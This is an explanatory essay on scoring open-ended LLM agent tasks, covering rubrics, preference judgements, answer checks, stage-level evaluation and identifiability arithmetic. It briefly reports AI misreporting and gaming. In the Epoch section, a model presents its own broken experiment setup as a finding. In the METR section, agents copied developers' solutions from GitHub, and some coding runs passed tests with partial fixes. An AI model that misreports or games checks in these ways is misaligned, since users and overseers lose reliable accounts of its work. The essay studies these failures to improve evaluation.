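# Holistic rubrics and preference judgements for open-ended LLM tasks, and what they show about each stage of the work

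## The terms, and where overall scoring came from

Language models now do many open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable outputs and no single answer to match against. Writing a research report is one example, and handling a customer complaint through a company's order system is another. People who evaluate such work usually rely on an overall score, which is one rating, one rubric total or one verdict for a whole piece of work. The grader is often another language model. Psychologists and school examiners developed these methods for handwriting and essays in the first half of the twentieth century, and researchers adopted them for chatbots around 2023. Evaluators now apply them to agents. In an agent, a model pursues a long task by calling tools such as a web search, and the final text is only the last thing it produces.

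### An agent that writes a report

Suppose a city's transport office asks an agent whether electric buses have cost less to run than diesel ones in the cities that switched. The agent finds sources, extracts facts from them (costs per kilometre, dates, fleet sizes) and writes a report with citations. Real systems work much like this. The research agent in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) has only three tools, for searching the web, fetching a page and stopping, and writes its report from the pages it has gathered. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) divides the same work into planning, searching, reading, analysing and synthesising. Several agents can also share the work. In LC-ODR, the open-source system behind *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026), a planner writes a research brief, a supervisor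 splits it into subtasks, researcher agents search the web and condense what they find, and a reporter turns the results into a cited report.

A run is one execution of the task, from the request to the final output. If the transport office asks its question twice, the agent will probably search differently and write a different report, so a single run is weak evidence about the system. A trace is the record of a run, including the messages, tool calls, tool results and, where the evaluator can get it, the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a trial and uses transcript, trace and trajectory interchangeably. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Trace grading* uses trace for the end-to-end log and contrasts trace grading with "black-box" evaluation, which is less helpful for explaining why an agent failed.

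A step is a single action in the trace, such as one search or one fetched page. A stage is a group of steps with one purpose, and the bus report has three: finding sources, extracting facts and writing up. The steps can be counted from the log, but the evaluator decides how to group them into stages. If the agent stops writing to look up a missing fuel price, for example, the evaluator has to decide whether that search belongs to finding sources or to writing up. The systems just described divide the work into stages differently.

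An answer check is an automatic test of the final result against a known answer, a test suite or a database state. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its run by announcing a booking, and the check is whether the reservation exists in the database. For a coding agent, the check is usually whether the tests pass. An evaluator could check parts of the bus report this way, such as the size of one city's fleet, but there is no stored answer for whether the report weighed its evidence sensibly or left out the cities where the switch went badly.

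Stepwise competence is how reliably a system carries out each stage, as distinct from how good its final outputs are. Two systems might each produce a good bus report in 80 runs out of 100. The first fails in the other 20 because it misses the main sources, while the second finds the sources but misreads their cost tables. They have the same output quality but differ in stepwise competence, so a developer would have to fix different things in each.

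### Three ways of giving one score

With a holistic rubric, the grader reads descriptions of several quality levels and picks one level for the whole response. A 5 might be a report that a transport official could act on without further checking, and a 3 might be a report that is sound but omits important costs. The grader may consider sourcing, arithmetic and style, but no formula combines them into the score.

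An analytic rubric lists separate criteria, and the grader scores each one and adds up the results. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for research agents, gives every criterion a weight between −5 and 5, with negative weights penalising faults. Such a rubric for the bus report might award 5 points for comparing running costs in at least five cities and 3 for stating all costs in one currency, and deduct 5 for citing a source that does not exist. A report that meets the first two criteria but invents a source would get 3 points out of a possible 8. Other rubrics mark each item pass or fail. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, uses "analytic" only for graded dimensions and calls the pass-or-fail kind "atomic". In the older two-way division, both kinds are analytic because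 the total comes from parts.

A preference judgement is a verdict on which of two outputs is better, sometimes with a tie allowed. The grader doesn't need a rating scale or a list of criteria. The verdict doesn't show how good either output is, so the better of two bus reports may still be useless to the transport office. Producing a ranking requires comparisons of many pairs and usually a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry, which uses the wins and losses to estimate each competitor's strength.

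Any of these scores can come from an expert, a crowd worker or a judge, meaning a language model used as a grader. Experts vary in how closely they specialise in what they grade or write criteria for. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys grade legal work, and valued the time for about 3,000 judgements on 30 tasks at roughly $48,500. The experts who wrote the criteria for Sharma and colleagues had strong science and engineering backgrounds and worked on topics they knew, but were not specialists in the subject of each question. Crowd graders are cheaper and more numerous, and their scores reflect the tastes of ordinary users. A judge is cheaper still and can read thousands of reports overnight, though Anthropic warns that a judge's verdicts vary from call to call and need calibration against human graders. Often experts write the criteria and a judge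 does the scoring.

### From handwriting to chatbots

Preference judgements got their theory from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, asked how to measure something like the excellence of handwriting, for which no ruler exists. His starting point was that people are inconsistent. Shown the same two specimens on different days, an observer will sometimes prefer the first and sometimes the second, because the impression that each specimen makes fluctuates. Thurstone turned the inconsistency into the unit of measurement. The more often observers prefer one specimen to the other, the further apart the two must lie on the scale. In the simplest version of the law, where every specimen's impression fluctuates by the same amount and independently of the other's, the distance is

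S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × x₁₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens and x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the proportion of judgements in favour of the first. If observers split evenly, x₁₂ is zero and the specimens share a position. If 76% prefer the first, x₁₂ is about 0.71 and the distance comes to one unit, a unit being the standard deviation of the impressions that one specimen makes.

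Thurstone wrote that the first requirement is to specify what the observers are to compare, and he called the resulting scale an artificial construct. He also thought it safe to pool a group's verdicts only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Readers of a long report can easily be split in this way. If half of them care mainly about citations and the other half about brevity, the calculation will still place every report on a single scale, which will not describe the preferences of either half.

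Schools, by contrast, came to overall scoring because competent examiners gave the same essay very different marks. Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, define holistic scoring as giving a whole essay one mark on a consistent scale, with the final score drawn from two or more independent ratings. They use "connoisseurship" for a single reader applying a private standard. By that definition, one call to one LLM judge that returns "7 out of 10" is closer to connoisseurship than to holistic scoring, whatever the prompt contains.

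Around 1934, Philip Hartog and Edmond Rhodes made the first large comparison of the two kinds of rubric. They had ten experienced teachers mark 75 children's essays by general impression on a hundred-point scale, then mark another 75 by adding up separate scores for ideas, vocabulary, grammar and punctuation, sentence structure, spelling and handwriting. The impression marks spread more widely and the analytic marks were more lenient. The two sets contained different essays, supposedly of equal quality, so the result is only suggestive. A few years later, B. M. D. Cast found analytic marking slightly better at telling candidates apart, but each of Cast's twelve teachers used their habitual method, so the difference could have come from the teachers rather than the methods.

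Stephen Wiseman took the opposite view. In Devon, from 1940, four teachers read each borderline essay in the examination for grammar school places and marked it quickly on a 13-point scale, and their marks were averaged. Wiseman, who later ran the examination, published a defence of the system in 1949. As Haswell and Elliot recount, he had often marked essays analytically and found that the obviously best one did not come top. He still granted that analytic marking had clear advantages for teaching. The two positions conflict less than they first seem to, because an examiner with a fixed number of school places needs an order of merit, whereas a teacher has to tell a pupil what to work on.

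*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) brought overall scoring into common use for language models. Existing benchmarks mostly tested short answers that a program could check, and they could not distinguish chatbots that users liked from the base models they were built on. MT-Bench consisted of 80 two-turn questions, on subjects from travel writing to algebra. Chatbot Arena was a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better reply, and it collected around 30,000 votes in its first month. As with the older methods, a judge could either score a single answer or choose between two. On MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 as a judge agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. The paper also documented biases, such as favouring whichever answer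 came first, but the agreement figures made GPT-4 look like a reasonable and cheaper substitute for human judges. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledged that they had combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one metric.

In all these cases, judges assessed a finished text. Hartog's teachers had no record of how a child planned an essay, and there was seldom much process to inspect behind a chatbot's reply in 2023. An agent's report does have a process to inspect, recorded in a trace that may run to hundreds of steps.

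### Detail in the criteria and detail in the stages

Chen and colleagues classify rubrics on two dimensions that are easy to confuse. One is how finely the rubric divides quality, from a single judgement down to pass-or-fail items. The other is whether it applies to the output or to the process behind it. Evaluators who find a single rating too crude often write more criteria, which makes the rubric finer but does not necessarily make it assess the process.

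Most rubrics for research reports are of that sort. Sharma and colleagues attach 20 to 43 criteria to each task and describe them as outcome-based. The criteria concern what the answer covers, how well it connects its material, whether its references support it and how clearly it reads. *LifeSearch* (2026) averages 19.8 pass-or-fail criteria per task, which together describe a satisfactory report. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has a judge apply 101 items to every report, and a separate module checks the report's claims against outside sources. Even that module starts from the report's sentences, not from what the agent did. Suppose the bus report fails the criterion "compares running costs in at least five cities". The agent may never have found the fifth city, or found it and failed to extract the figure, or extracted the figure and dropped it while writing. More criteria about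 the text would describe the gap more exactly but would not show which stage caused it.

Much shorter rubrics can provide the second kind of detail. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, has only 4 to 13 criteria per task, but they follow the steps needed to complete it, so a failed criterion also shows where in the task the agent failed. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) tests agents on whole research projects. Each stage has its own rubric, which the judge scores in a separate call, and the stages include literature review, method design, experiment planning and experimental execution. The stage scores are then combined into a weighted total, which by itself doesn't show how the agent did at each stage. *MiroEval* (2026) grades both the research process and the report, and compares the two to see whether the agent's findings during the process appear in the report.

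Stage scores take more work, because someone has to define the stages, obtain the traces and grade them. Whether the extra work is justified depends on how much an evaluator can learn without it. An answer check on the bus report would confirm or reject a few figures. An overall score covers far more of the report, and a careful grader might notice thin sourcing or a cost that makes no sense. Can overall scores reveal failures at particular stages that answer checks miss? The same question arises for coordination failures, which are failures in how agents divide, pass on or check work even when each could do its own part. For example, one agent might record a running cost correctly for 2019, while the agent that writes the report receives the figure without the year.

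## When checking the final answer is not enough

An answer check takes few resources to run and doesn't depend on a grader's taste, so an evaluator who has one should first ask whether it is enough on its own. The best evidence on this question comes from software. Most coding benchmarks include a test suite, which serves as an answer check, and software projects have maintainers who decide which changes to accept. Researchers can therefore compare the test results with an expert's judgement of the same code.

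### Code that passes its tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has made this comparison twice. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. Human developers had taken 1.3 hours per issue on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues without seeing the developers' tests, and its code passed all of them 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions, one per issue, and found none that the project could merge, or accept into its code, without substantial further work.

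Four of those 15 submissions passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The 11 submissions that failed the tests had similar rates of missing tests, poor documentation and bad formatting, so in this small sample, passing the tests barely predicted the quality of the rest of the work.

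METR called the review holistic, but in practice the reviewers used a strict analytic rubric. They looked for five specific faults and rejected a submission if they found even one. The two projects also have unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not the maintainers, so the score of zero out of 15 probably exaggerates the problem.

A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), avoided several of these weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

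METR treated that 68% as the ceiling, so if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, the model's adjusted score was 50%. On this scale, the merge rate averaged 24 points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

Maintainers rejected some changes over style and project conventions, and others because the code broke something else in the project or did not solve the problem in the issue, so taste explains only part of the gap. When METR used a more lenient standard, accepting any change the maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were still roughly half of what the tests implied.

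The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise after a review, and METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what models can do. All five models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the size of the gap may have changed. The finding more likely to last is that a test suite covers only part of what a maintainer wants. However, an evaluator who replaces the tests with one expert's verdict will get noisy results, because experts turned down almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted.

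### Top of the index, below standard at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared how AI models perform on benchmarks with how they perform on its own staff's work. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score was the share of rubric items that a model's output met, under the standards Epoch applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

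Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues still count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work from an employee. The models may also have earned their points on the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. An automatic check that the experiment had finished and produced results would probably have passed this work. An expert who knows how such experiments go wrong can trace the odd finding back to the set-up, so expert judgement of a finished product can sometimes reveal a failure at an earlier stage.

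Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the index. The index was also an imperfect guide to how models compared on the work tasks. In October, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but only level with it on those tasks.

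This evidence is weaker than METR's on one point. METR had the same code graded in two ways, while Epoch's index and its work tasks differ in content as well as in grading. A model that does well on the index may therefore do worse on the work tasks because the tasks are different, rather than because of how they are graded. With only 11 tasks in October's set, two or three unusual results could also change which model comes out ahead. Epoch's results are a good reason not to choose a model for office work by its benchmark rank, but they cannot show how much answer checks in particular miss.

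### A good reply and a wrong transaction

Customer service allows a cleaner comparison, because each run leaves behind both a conversation and a database. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, tested 16 systems on 555 simulated tasks in nine business areas, including retail, travel and payments, with another model playing the customer. Each task has its own list of requirements, drawn from six families:

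- the tool calls that the agent must make
- the arguments of those calls, such as the right account number
- the order of the calls
- the content of the reply
- the final state of the database
- actions that the agent must not take and records that it must not change

A run succeeds only if it meets every requirement on its list. A model judge assesses the reply using the customer's instructions and the visible messages, and programs check everything else.

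Banerjee and colleagues compared this strict standard with grading only the reply for four of the systems, and found that grading only the reply raised success rates by 10.5 to 11.0 points. Most of the difference came from tool calls. When the researchers also required the right calls, 45 to 50 of the 555 tasks no longer counted as successes. In one run, the agent's reply, its tool calls and their order were all acceptable, but a $15.50 checkout had gone through twice. Only the database check caught the error, which had left the customer with 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

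There is a stronger case here for checking the database than for adding more judgement, because a grader who sees only the conversation cannot know that the checkout ran twice. The database state is a final result, just as the reply is, so an evaluator should decide which final results matter before deciding who should grade them. Checking only for forbidden actions would also mislead, since an agent that does nothing would pass. On the 165 tasks with prohibitions, the 16 systems avoided every forbidden action in 91.2% of runs but met the full list of requirements in only 66.8%.

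Some of the 10.5 to 11.0 points may come from errors in the strict standard. The researchers confirmed that a reference solution could pass each task, but other acceptable solutions might still fail. This risk is greatest in the 164 tasks where the list prescribes the order of the calls.

Even an accurate check can mislead if it is applied to a single run. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in each of the second and third rounds of testing, but 30 tasks had different outcomes in the two rounds. Its average over three rounds was 85.5%, but it passed only 78.2% of the tasks every time. A company that wants to know whether an agent will handle refunds reliably needs the 78.2% figure.

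### Passing by luck

Even a complete check of the final result does not show how the agent reached it. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call a coding run a "lucky pass" if it passes the tests after a poor process. They collected 2,614 runs of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

To score the process, a program first labels every step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning). The label depends on the earlier steps, so reading a file counts as exploration at the start of a run, but rereading it after editing it counts as verification. On a sample of 200 steps, the program's labels matched the consensus of seven annotators 93.8% of the time.

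The program then merges several passing runs of the same task, five in the main experiment, into a branching map of known solutions. Runs that begin the same way share a path, and the path splits where they diverge. A run never contributes to the map that the program scores it against. Only 47 tasks had enough passing runs for this, which left 1,815 runs, 1,136 of them passes. The program compares each run with the map and combines four measures, here all put on a scale from 0 to 100:

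score = 0.20 × alignment + 0.15 × coverage + 0.30 × coherence + 0.35 × timing

Alignment is high when the run follows the steps on the map in roughly the right order, and coverage is the share of the map's steps that it includes in any order. Timing compares how much exploration, implementation and verification the run contains in its early, middle and late thirds with the proportions on the map. Coherence does not depend on the map. Leaving out a tiny constant, and before scaling, it is

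coherence = forward moves ÷ (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries ÷ all moves)

Going from exploration to implementation is a forward move, and going from verification back to exploration is a backward move. A blind retry repeats much the same action after a failure. A clean run scores 1, and an example run with two backward moves and four blind retries scores about 0.5.

Sahoo and colleagues use a second formula to sort the passing runs into ideal, solid and lucky. It draws on similar measures and adds 10 points for passing the tests. A passing run that scores below 47 counts as lucky. Of the 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) were lucky, and the rate varied from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

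In 42 of the 122 runs, the agent tried one thing after another until something worked. In 19 it made a quick fix and never verified it, and in 5 it explored for far too long. Another 41 were partial fixes that passed because the tests did not cover the rest of the problem, the same weakness in the tests that METR's maintainers found. The last 15 were valid solutions that differed from the map, and excluding them lowers the rate to 9.4%. Excluding the partial fixes as well leaves 66 runs, about 6% of the passes, in which the only complaint is about the process.

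Some of the cases also look more like faulty records or tests than luck. One task, fixing a bug in the Python library Requests, accounts for 16 of the lucky passes. In one, the agent wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the library. In another, it read and searched files for 34 steps without making an edit. Unrepaired code should fail a test for the repair, so either the tests were too weak or the trace was missing an edit.

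The score is also only moderately related to whether a run passes. Given one passing and one failing run at random, the first formula ranks the passing run higher about 77% of the time. Comparing each run with the most similar passing run does better, at about 81%. With a cut-off, the formula classifies 72% of runs correctly, whereas calling every run a pass would be right 63% of the time. A process score that matched the test results exactly would add nothing to them. But the researchers chose the weights to predict passing on a separate set of 278 runs, and rules rather than human reviewers decided which passes were lucky. Roughly two thirds of the points in the second formula depend on resemblance to earlier passing runs, so an unusual but sensible approach can lose many of them.

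The 10.7% is therefore a rough estimate, but individual traces show that the problem is real. On a one-line bug in the web framework Django, GPT-4.1 made the right edit and ran the tests successfully at step 43. It then kept searching the same directories for another 57 steps, and the whole run used 2.6 million tokens. A maintainer who only ran the test suite or reviewed the code would find nothing wrong.

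### Checks that fail good work

Answer checks can also reject correct work. Suppose a program checks the bus report for one city's running cost by searching for the text "€1.12 per km". It would fail a report that gives the same cost as "112 cents per kilometre". Software tests can have the same problem. In METR's 2025 study, one of the developers' tests required a function to declare exactly three arguments. A version that collected its arguments in a list could return the right result every time and still fail. The issue had specified the three arguments, so the test was defensible, but a developer can easily write a similar test for a detail that the instructions never mentioned.

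Open-ended tasks make the problem worse. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) built 82 tasks around the daily work of a research intern. They graded them without a model judge so that the results would be reproducible, but this required extensive pattern matching in the test code, which they acknowledge made the evaluation less robust.

To check how often SWE-bench Verified's tests reject valid work, METR showed maintainers 31 changes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. That is reassuring, but with so few issues the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. SWE-bench Verified is also a favourable case, because people had already screened out tests that would reject valid fixes. Even so, *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in February 2026 that test design and contamination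 (models may have seen the benchmark's material in training) now limit the benchmark's use for measuring the best models.

Before relying on a check, an evaluator can run it on several good answers that differ in wording and format, then read a sample of the failed runs. If the check rejects good answers, loosening it is not always the right response, because a pattern that accepts every phrasing may also accept wrong answers. A narrow check on a well-chosen fact can be useful even in open-ended work. In one task by Wang and colleagues, the agent reviews a scientific manuscript with fabricated data, and the identical final digits of all the results reveal the fabrication. Only one of the 16 combinations of model and agent software detected it. Most of the others found lesser flaws, and a grader judging by general impression might have given those reviews a good mark.

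### Choosing a method

Checking the final answer is enough when the evaluator can specify everything that matters about the result, including what must stay unchanged, and when different good solutions all pass. Booking a flight is one such task. The check should cover the database as well as the reply, and the agent should attempt each task several times.

Overall judgement is worth adding when people will have to use or maintain the result and care about qualities that no test covers, as with a code change or the bus report. The answer check can remain as a first filter, so that experts grade only the runs that pass it. Mixing in some work already known to be good, as METR did, shows how often the experts reject such work.

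If the evaluator needs to know how the agent reached its result, neither method is enough. While reviewing runs for the 2025 study, METR discovered that in several of them the agent had found the human developer's solution on GitHub, and it excluded those runs. Copied code can pass every test and satisfy a strict reviewer. Similarly, a bus report could be well written and have correct figures, but take them all from one blog post that summarises the original studies. To detect such problems, someone has to read the trace or score its stages separately.

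## What one overall score can say about the stages

Some limits on what an overall score can show about the stages are simple arithmetic and hold however good the grader is. Suppose the agent that writes the bus report finds adequate sources in 70% of its runs, extracts the facts correctly in 80% and writes them up well in 90%. Suppose also that a run succeeds only if all three stages do, and that the stages are independent, so a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The agent's success rate is then

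0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504

### Different agents with the same score

A second agent that finds sources in 90% of runs, extracts facts in 80% and writes well in only 70% also has a success rate of 0.504. A third that succeeds 79.6% of the time at every stage has the same overall rate. Even a million runs of the same task would only make the estimate of 0.504 more precise, without showing which of the three agents produced it. Statisticians call stage rates like these non-identifiable, because different values predict exactly the same data.

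The overall rate does limit what the stage rates can be. No stage can succeed less often than the whole run, so every stage here must have a rate of at least 0.504, and at least one must be at 0.796 or below. These limits are most useful for very good agents. If an agent succeeds in 98% of its runs, no stage fails more than 2% of the time, and the evaluator hardly needs stage scores. If it succeeds in only 50%, any of the three stages could be the weak one.

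Single runs have the same problem. Three stages that each pass or fail can combine in eight ways, and the run fails in seven of them. The score is coarse in the sense that it gives many patterns of stage results the same value, so nobody can recover the pattern from the score alone.

In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five robot-control models on putting a peg into a hole. All five had overall success rates between 0 and 3%, but OpenVLA-OFT grasped the peg in 47% of trials and aligned it with the hole in 19%, while π0.5 grasped it in 39% and never aligned it.

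A low score can also lead an evaluator to blame the wrong stage. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash at first seemed bad at reusing something it had obtained earlier. Checkpoints during the run showed that it had mostly failed to obtain anything to reuse.

The same difficulty arises in asking whether agents tend to fail early or late in a long task. METR summarises an agent by its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. Later analyses of the same kind of curve, which plots success rate against task length, concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curve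 can't settle the question, because a falling, constant or rising risk can all produce the same curve if tasks differ in difficulty.

Repeated runs help Zhao a little in working out how the risk changes, because they show how much success varies between tasks. In one of Zhao's examples, at the length where single runs succeed half the time, two runs of a task both succeed in 33% of cases if the risk falls, 36% if it is constant and 43% if it rises. But this method depends on a model of how difficulty varies, and even then it can't distinguish a rising risk from long tasks being harder than their human times suggest. Distinguishing them requires running the same task at several lengths.

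### How much information fits in a score

An overall score with m possible values can carry at most log₂ m bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A preference verdict without ties carries at most 1 bit, and a five-level rating at most 2.32 bits. If the evaluator divides the bus report into six stages that each pass or fail, there are 64 possible patterns of results, and identifying one can take up to 6 bits. At least one of the five ratings must therefore cover 13 or more patterns.

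The gap is often smaller than these maximums suggest. If each of the six stages independently passes 90% of the time, the pattern of passes and failures contains only about 2.8 bits, because each result is fairly predictable. The whole run succeeds about 53% of the time, so a pass-or-fail verdict provides almost 1 bit, roughly a third of the information in the pattern.

A finer scale doesn't by itself show which stages failed. A mark out of 100 has enough values for all 64 patterns, and an evaluator could give each pattern a different total by weighting the six stages 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. But few people would accept that writing matters 32 times as much as planning. With equal weights there are only seven possible totals, and a total of 5 means that one of the six stages failed but doesn't show which.

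### A weak stage in an average

Averaging makes a change in one stage harder to detect as well as harder to locate. Suppose an evaluator compares the old and new versions of an agent, scoring six stages from 0 to 1. The stage scores are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the update has lowered the score for extracting facts by 0.2. The number of runs needed for each version is about

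n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ drop)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. If the evaluator scores extraction directly, this comes to 36 runs per version.

Averaging all six stages with equal weight shrinks the drop from 0.2 to 0.033 and the standard deviation of the noise from 0.3 to 0.122. Because the drop shrinks more than the noise, the evaluator needs about 212 runs per version, six times as many, and would learn only that some stage had got worse. This estimate also assumes that the overall score reflects the full drop, which experiments with planted faults give reason to doubt.

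If the stage scores rise and fall together, perhaps because some questions are hard at every stage, averaging them cancels less noise. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of stages, the figure rises to about 742 runs. Giving both versions the same questions would remove some of that shared variation.

The formula also counts independent runs, and repeating a few questions doesn't produce many of those. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) shows that if the outcomes of repeated runs have a correlation of ρ, they count as at most 1/ρ independent runs, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.2, the limit is five. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) ran each long task five times in *APIFlow-Bench*, their benchmark for agents that use web services. They calculated that treating all the runs as independent would have made their margins of error about half as wide as they should be.

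Long runs add another difficulty, because later steps can blur the effects of earlier ones. Two quite different sets of sources may lead to much the same draft. Emadi assumes that at most a share η of the statistical difference between a good and a bad early step survives each later step. After d more steps, at most η^d remains, and the number of outcomes needed to detect the difference grows in proportion to 1/η^d. With η at 0.85, no more than about 20% is left after ten steps and 4% after twenty. Nobody knows a typical η for research agents, and it would be 1 if later steps preserved every difference. The result matters more for runs with hundreds of steps than for a report with three stages.

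### Recovering the stages by varying the tasks

The stages can be separated if the tasks use different combinations of them. For the bus question, one task could ask only for a table of costs, so that the agent finds sources and extracts facts but writes nothing up. Another could supply the sources and ask for a report. A third could ask for a report based on sources that the agent must find but that come with ready-made tables of figures. With the stage rates from before, the success rates would be

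finding × extracting = 0.56

extracting × writing = 0.72

finding × writing = 0.63

Multiplying 0.56 by 0.63 counts finding twice and the other two stages once each. Dividing by 0.72 removes the other two, which leaves the square of the rate for finding:

finding = √(0.56 × 0.63 ÷ 0.72) = √0.49 = 0.7

The same method gives 0.8 for extracting and 0.9 for writing. No grader has to read a trace.

Having as many tasks as stages is not always enough to work out each stage's success rate. Suppose four tasks pair planning with finding, finding with extracting, extracting with writing, and writing with planning. Multiplying the rates for planning and extracting by 1.1 and dividing those for finding and writing by 1.1 would leave all four tasks' success rates unchanged. Adding a fifth task that pairs planning with extracting would solve the problem.

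Evaluators can measure a stage more directly by giving it a correct input. If they give the agent a verified set of sources and check the facts it extracts, the success rate is the rate for extracting. This is also more precise. With 100 runs of each isolated stage, the standard errors for finding, extracting and writing are 4.6, 4.0 and 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.6, 5.3 and 6.0 for 100 runs of each paired task. Paired tasks are mainly useful when a stage produces nothing that can easily be graded on its own.

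Wan and colleagues built up the long tasks in their benchmark one part at a time. They also released each part as a separate task, which starts from the state left by a successful run of the earlier parts. If an agent fails a separate task, its own mistakes in earlier parts can't be the cause.

Developers can also change one component and keep the others fixed. Xu and colleagues replaced only the part of π0.5 that processes images. The model's success rate rose from 39% to 67% for grasping the peg and from 0 to 32% for aligning it. The original image processing had therefore been limiting both stages, which the near-zero overall score could not have shown.

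### Lessons from school tests and computer networks

Educational testers face a similar problem when they want to know which skills a pupil lacks but see only right and wrong answers. Their cognitive diagnosis models start from a table called a Q-matrix, which lists the skills each question requires. In a basic model called DINA, a pupil either has or lacks each skill. A pupil with every skill a question requires sometimes slips and gets it wrong, and a pupil who lacks any of them sometimes guesses correctly.

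Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, worked out exactly which tests can recover the slip rates, the guess rates and how common each combination of skills is:

- For every skill, at least one question requires that skill and no other.
- Every skill appears in at least three questions.
- After setting aside one single-skill question per skill, no two skills appear in exactly the same remaining questions.

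More data doesn't fix a test that breaks these rules. Gu and Xu simulated 100,000 people taking a ten-question test that broke the third rule. Two sets of values fitted the answers equally well, and the guess rate for the first question was 20% in one set and 32% in the other.

According to a formula in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018), a test of three skills needs at least six questions to work. Three bus tasks that isolate one stage each, plus the three paired tasks, would just meet the conditions. The calculation with square roots needed only three tasks because it assumed there were no lucky passes, but Sahoo and colleagues found that they do happen. Their effect may be modest. If 10% of the runs with a failed stage passed anyway, the estimate for the finding stage would be 0.73 instead of 0.70.

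The comparison with pupils is not exact, because DINA needs answers from many people, while an evaluator may have only one agent. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied a related model to the answers of 3,811 language models to 9,523 benchmark questions. GPT-4o-mini listed the skills each question required, and the researchers merged these into 100 groups. Across training runs with different random starting points, the skill estimates had an average correlation of 0.96, compared with about zero for a rival method that did not tie its dimensions to named skills. Skill profiles based on final answers can therefore be stable, given thousands of varied questions and a fixed table of the skills each one requires. But stable estimates can still be mislabelled, and human annotators rejected about one in six of the skill assignments they checked. The data also came from benchmark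 questions, not long runs divided into stages.

Network engineers have a problem even closer to that of judging stages from one overall score. They want to know where data packets are lost but can often observe only whether a packet arrived. *A Network Coding Approach to Loss Tomography* (2010) calculates a path's success rate from the success rates of its links, and describes networks in which one link can't be told apart from another. One remedy is to send a packet that splits into copies partway along, so that several receivers share the first part of the route.

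An evaluator can do the same with an agent by letting it find sources once, saving the result, and running the remaining stages twice from there. In the bus example, each continuation succeeds with probability 0.504, and both succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.72² = 0.363. The success rate for finding sources is then 0.504² ÷ 0.363 = 0.7. Ordinary repeat runs can't be used to calculate this rate because they don't share a stage.

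### What happens when the assumptions fail

These calculations depend on three assumptions, any of which may be false: that the stages are independent, that a stage is equally hard in every task that uses it, and that an agent never recovers from a failed stage.

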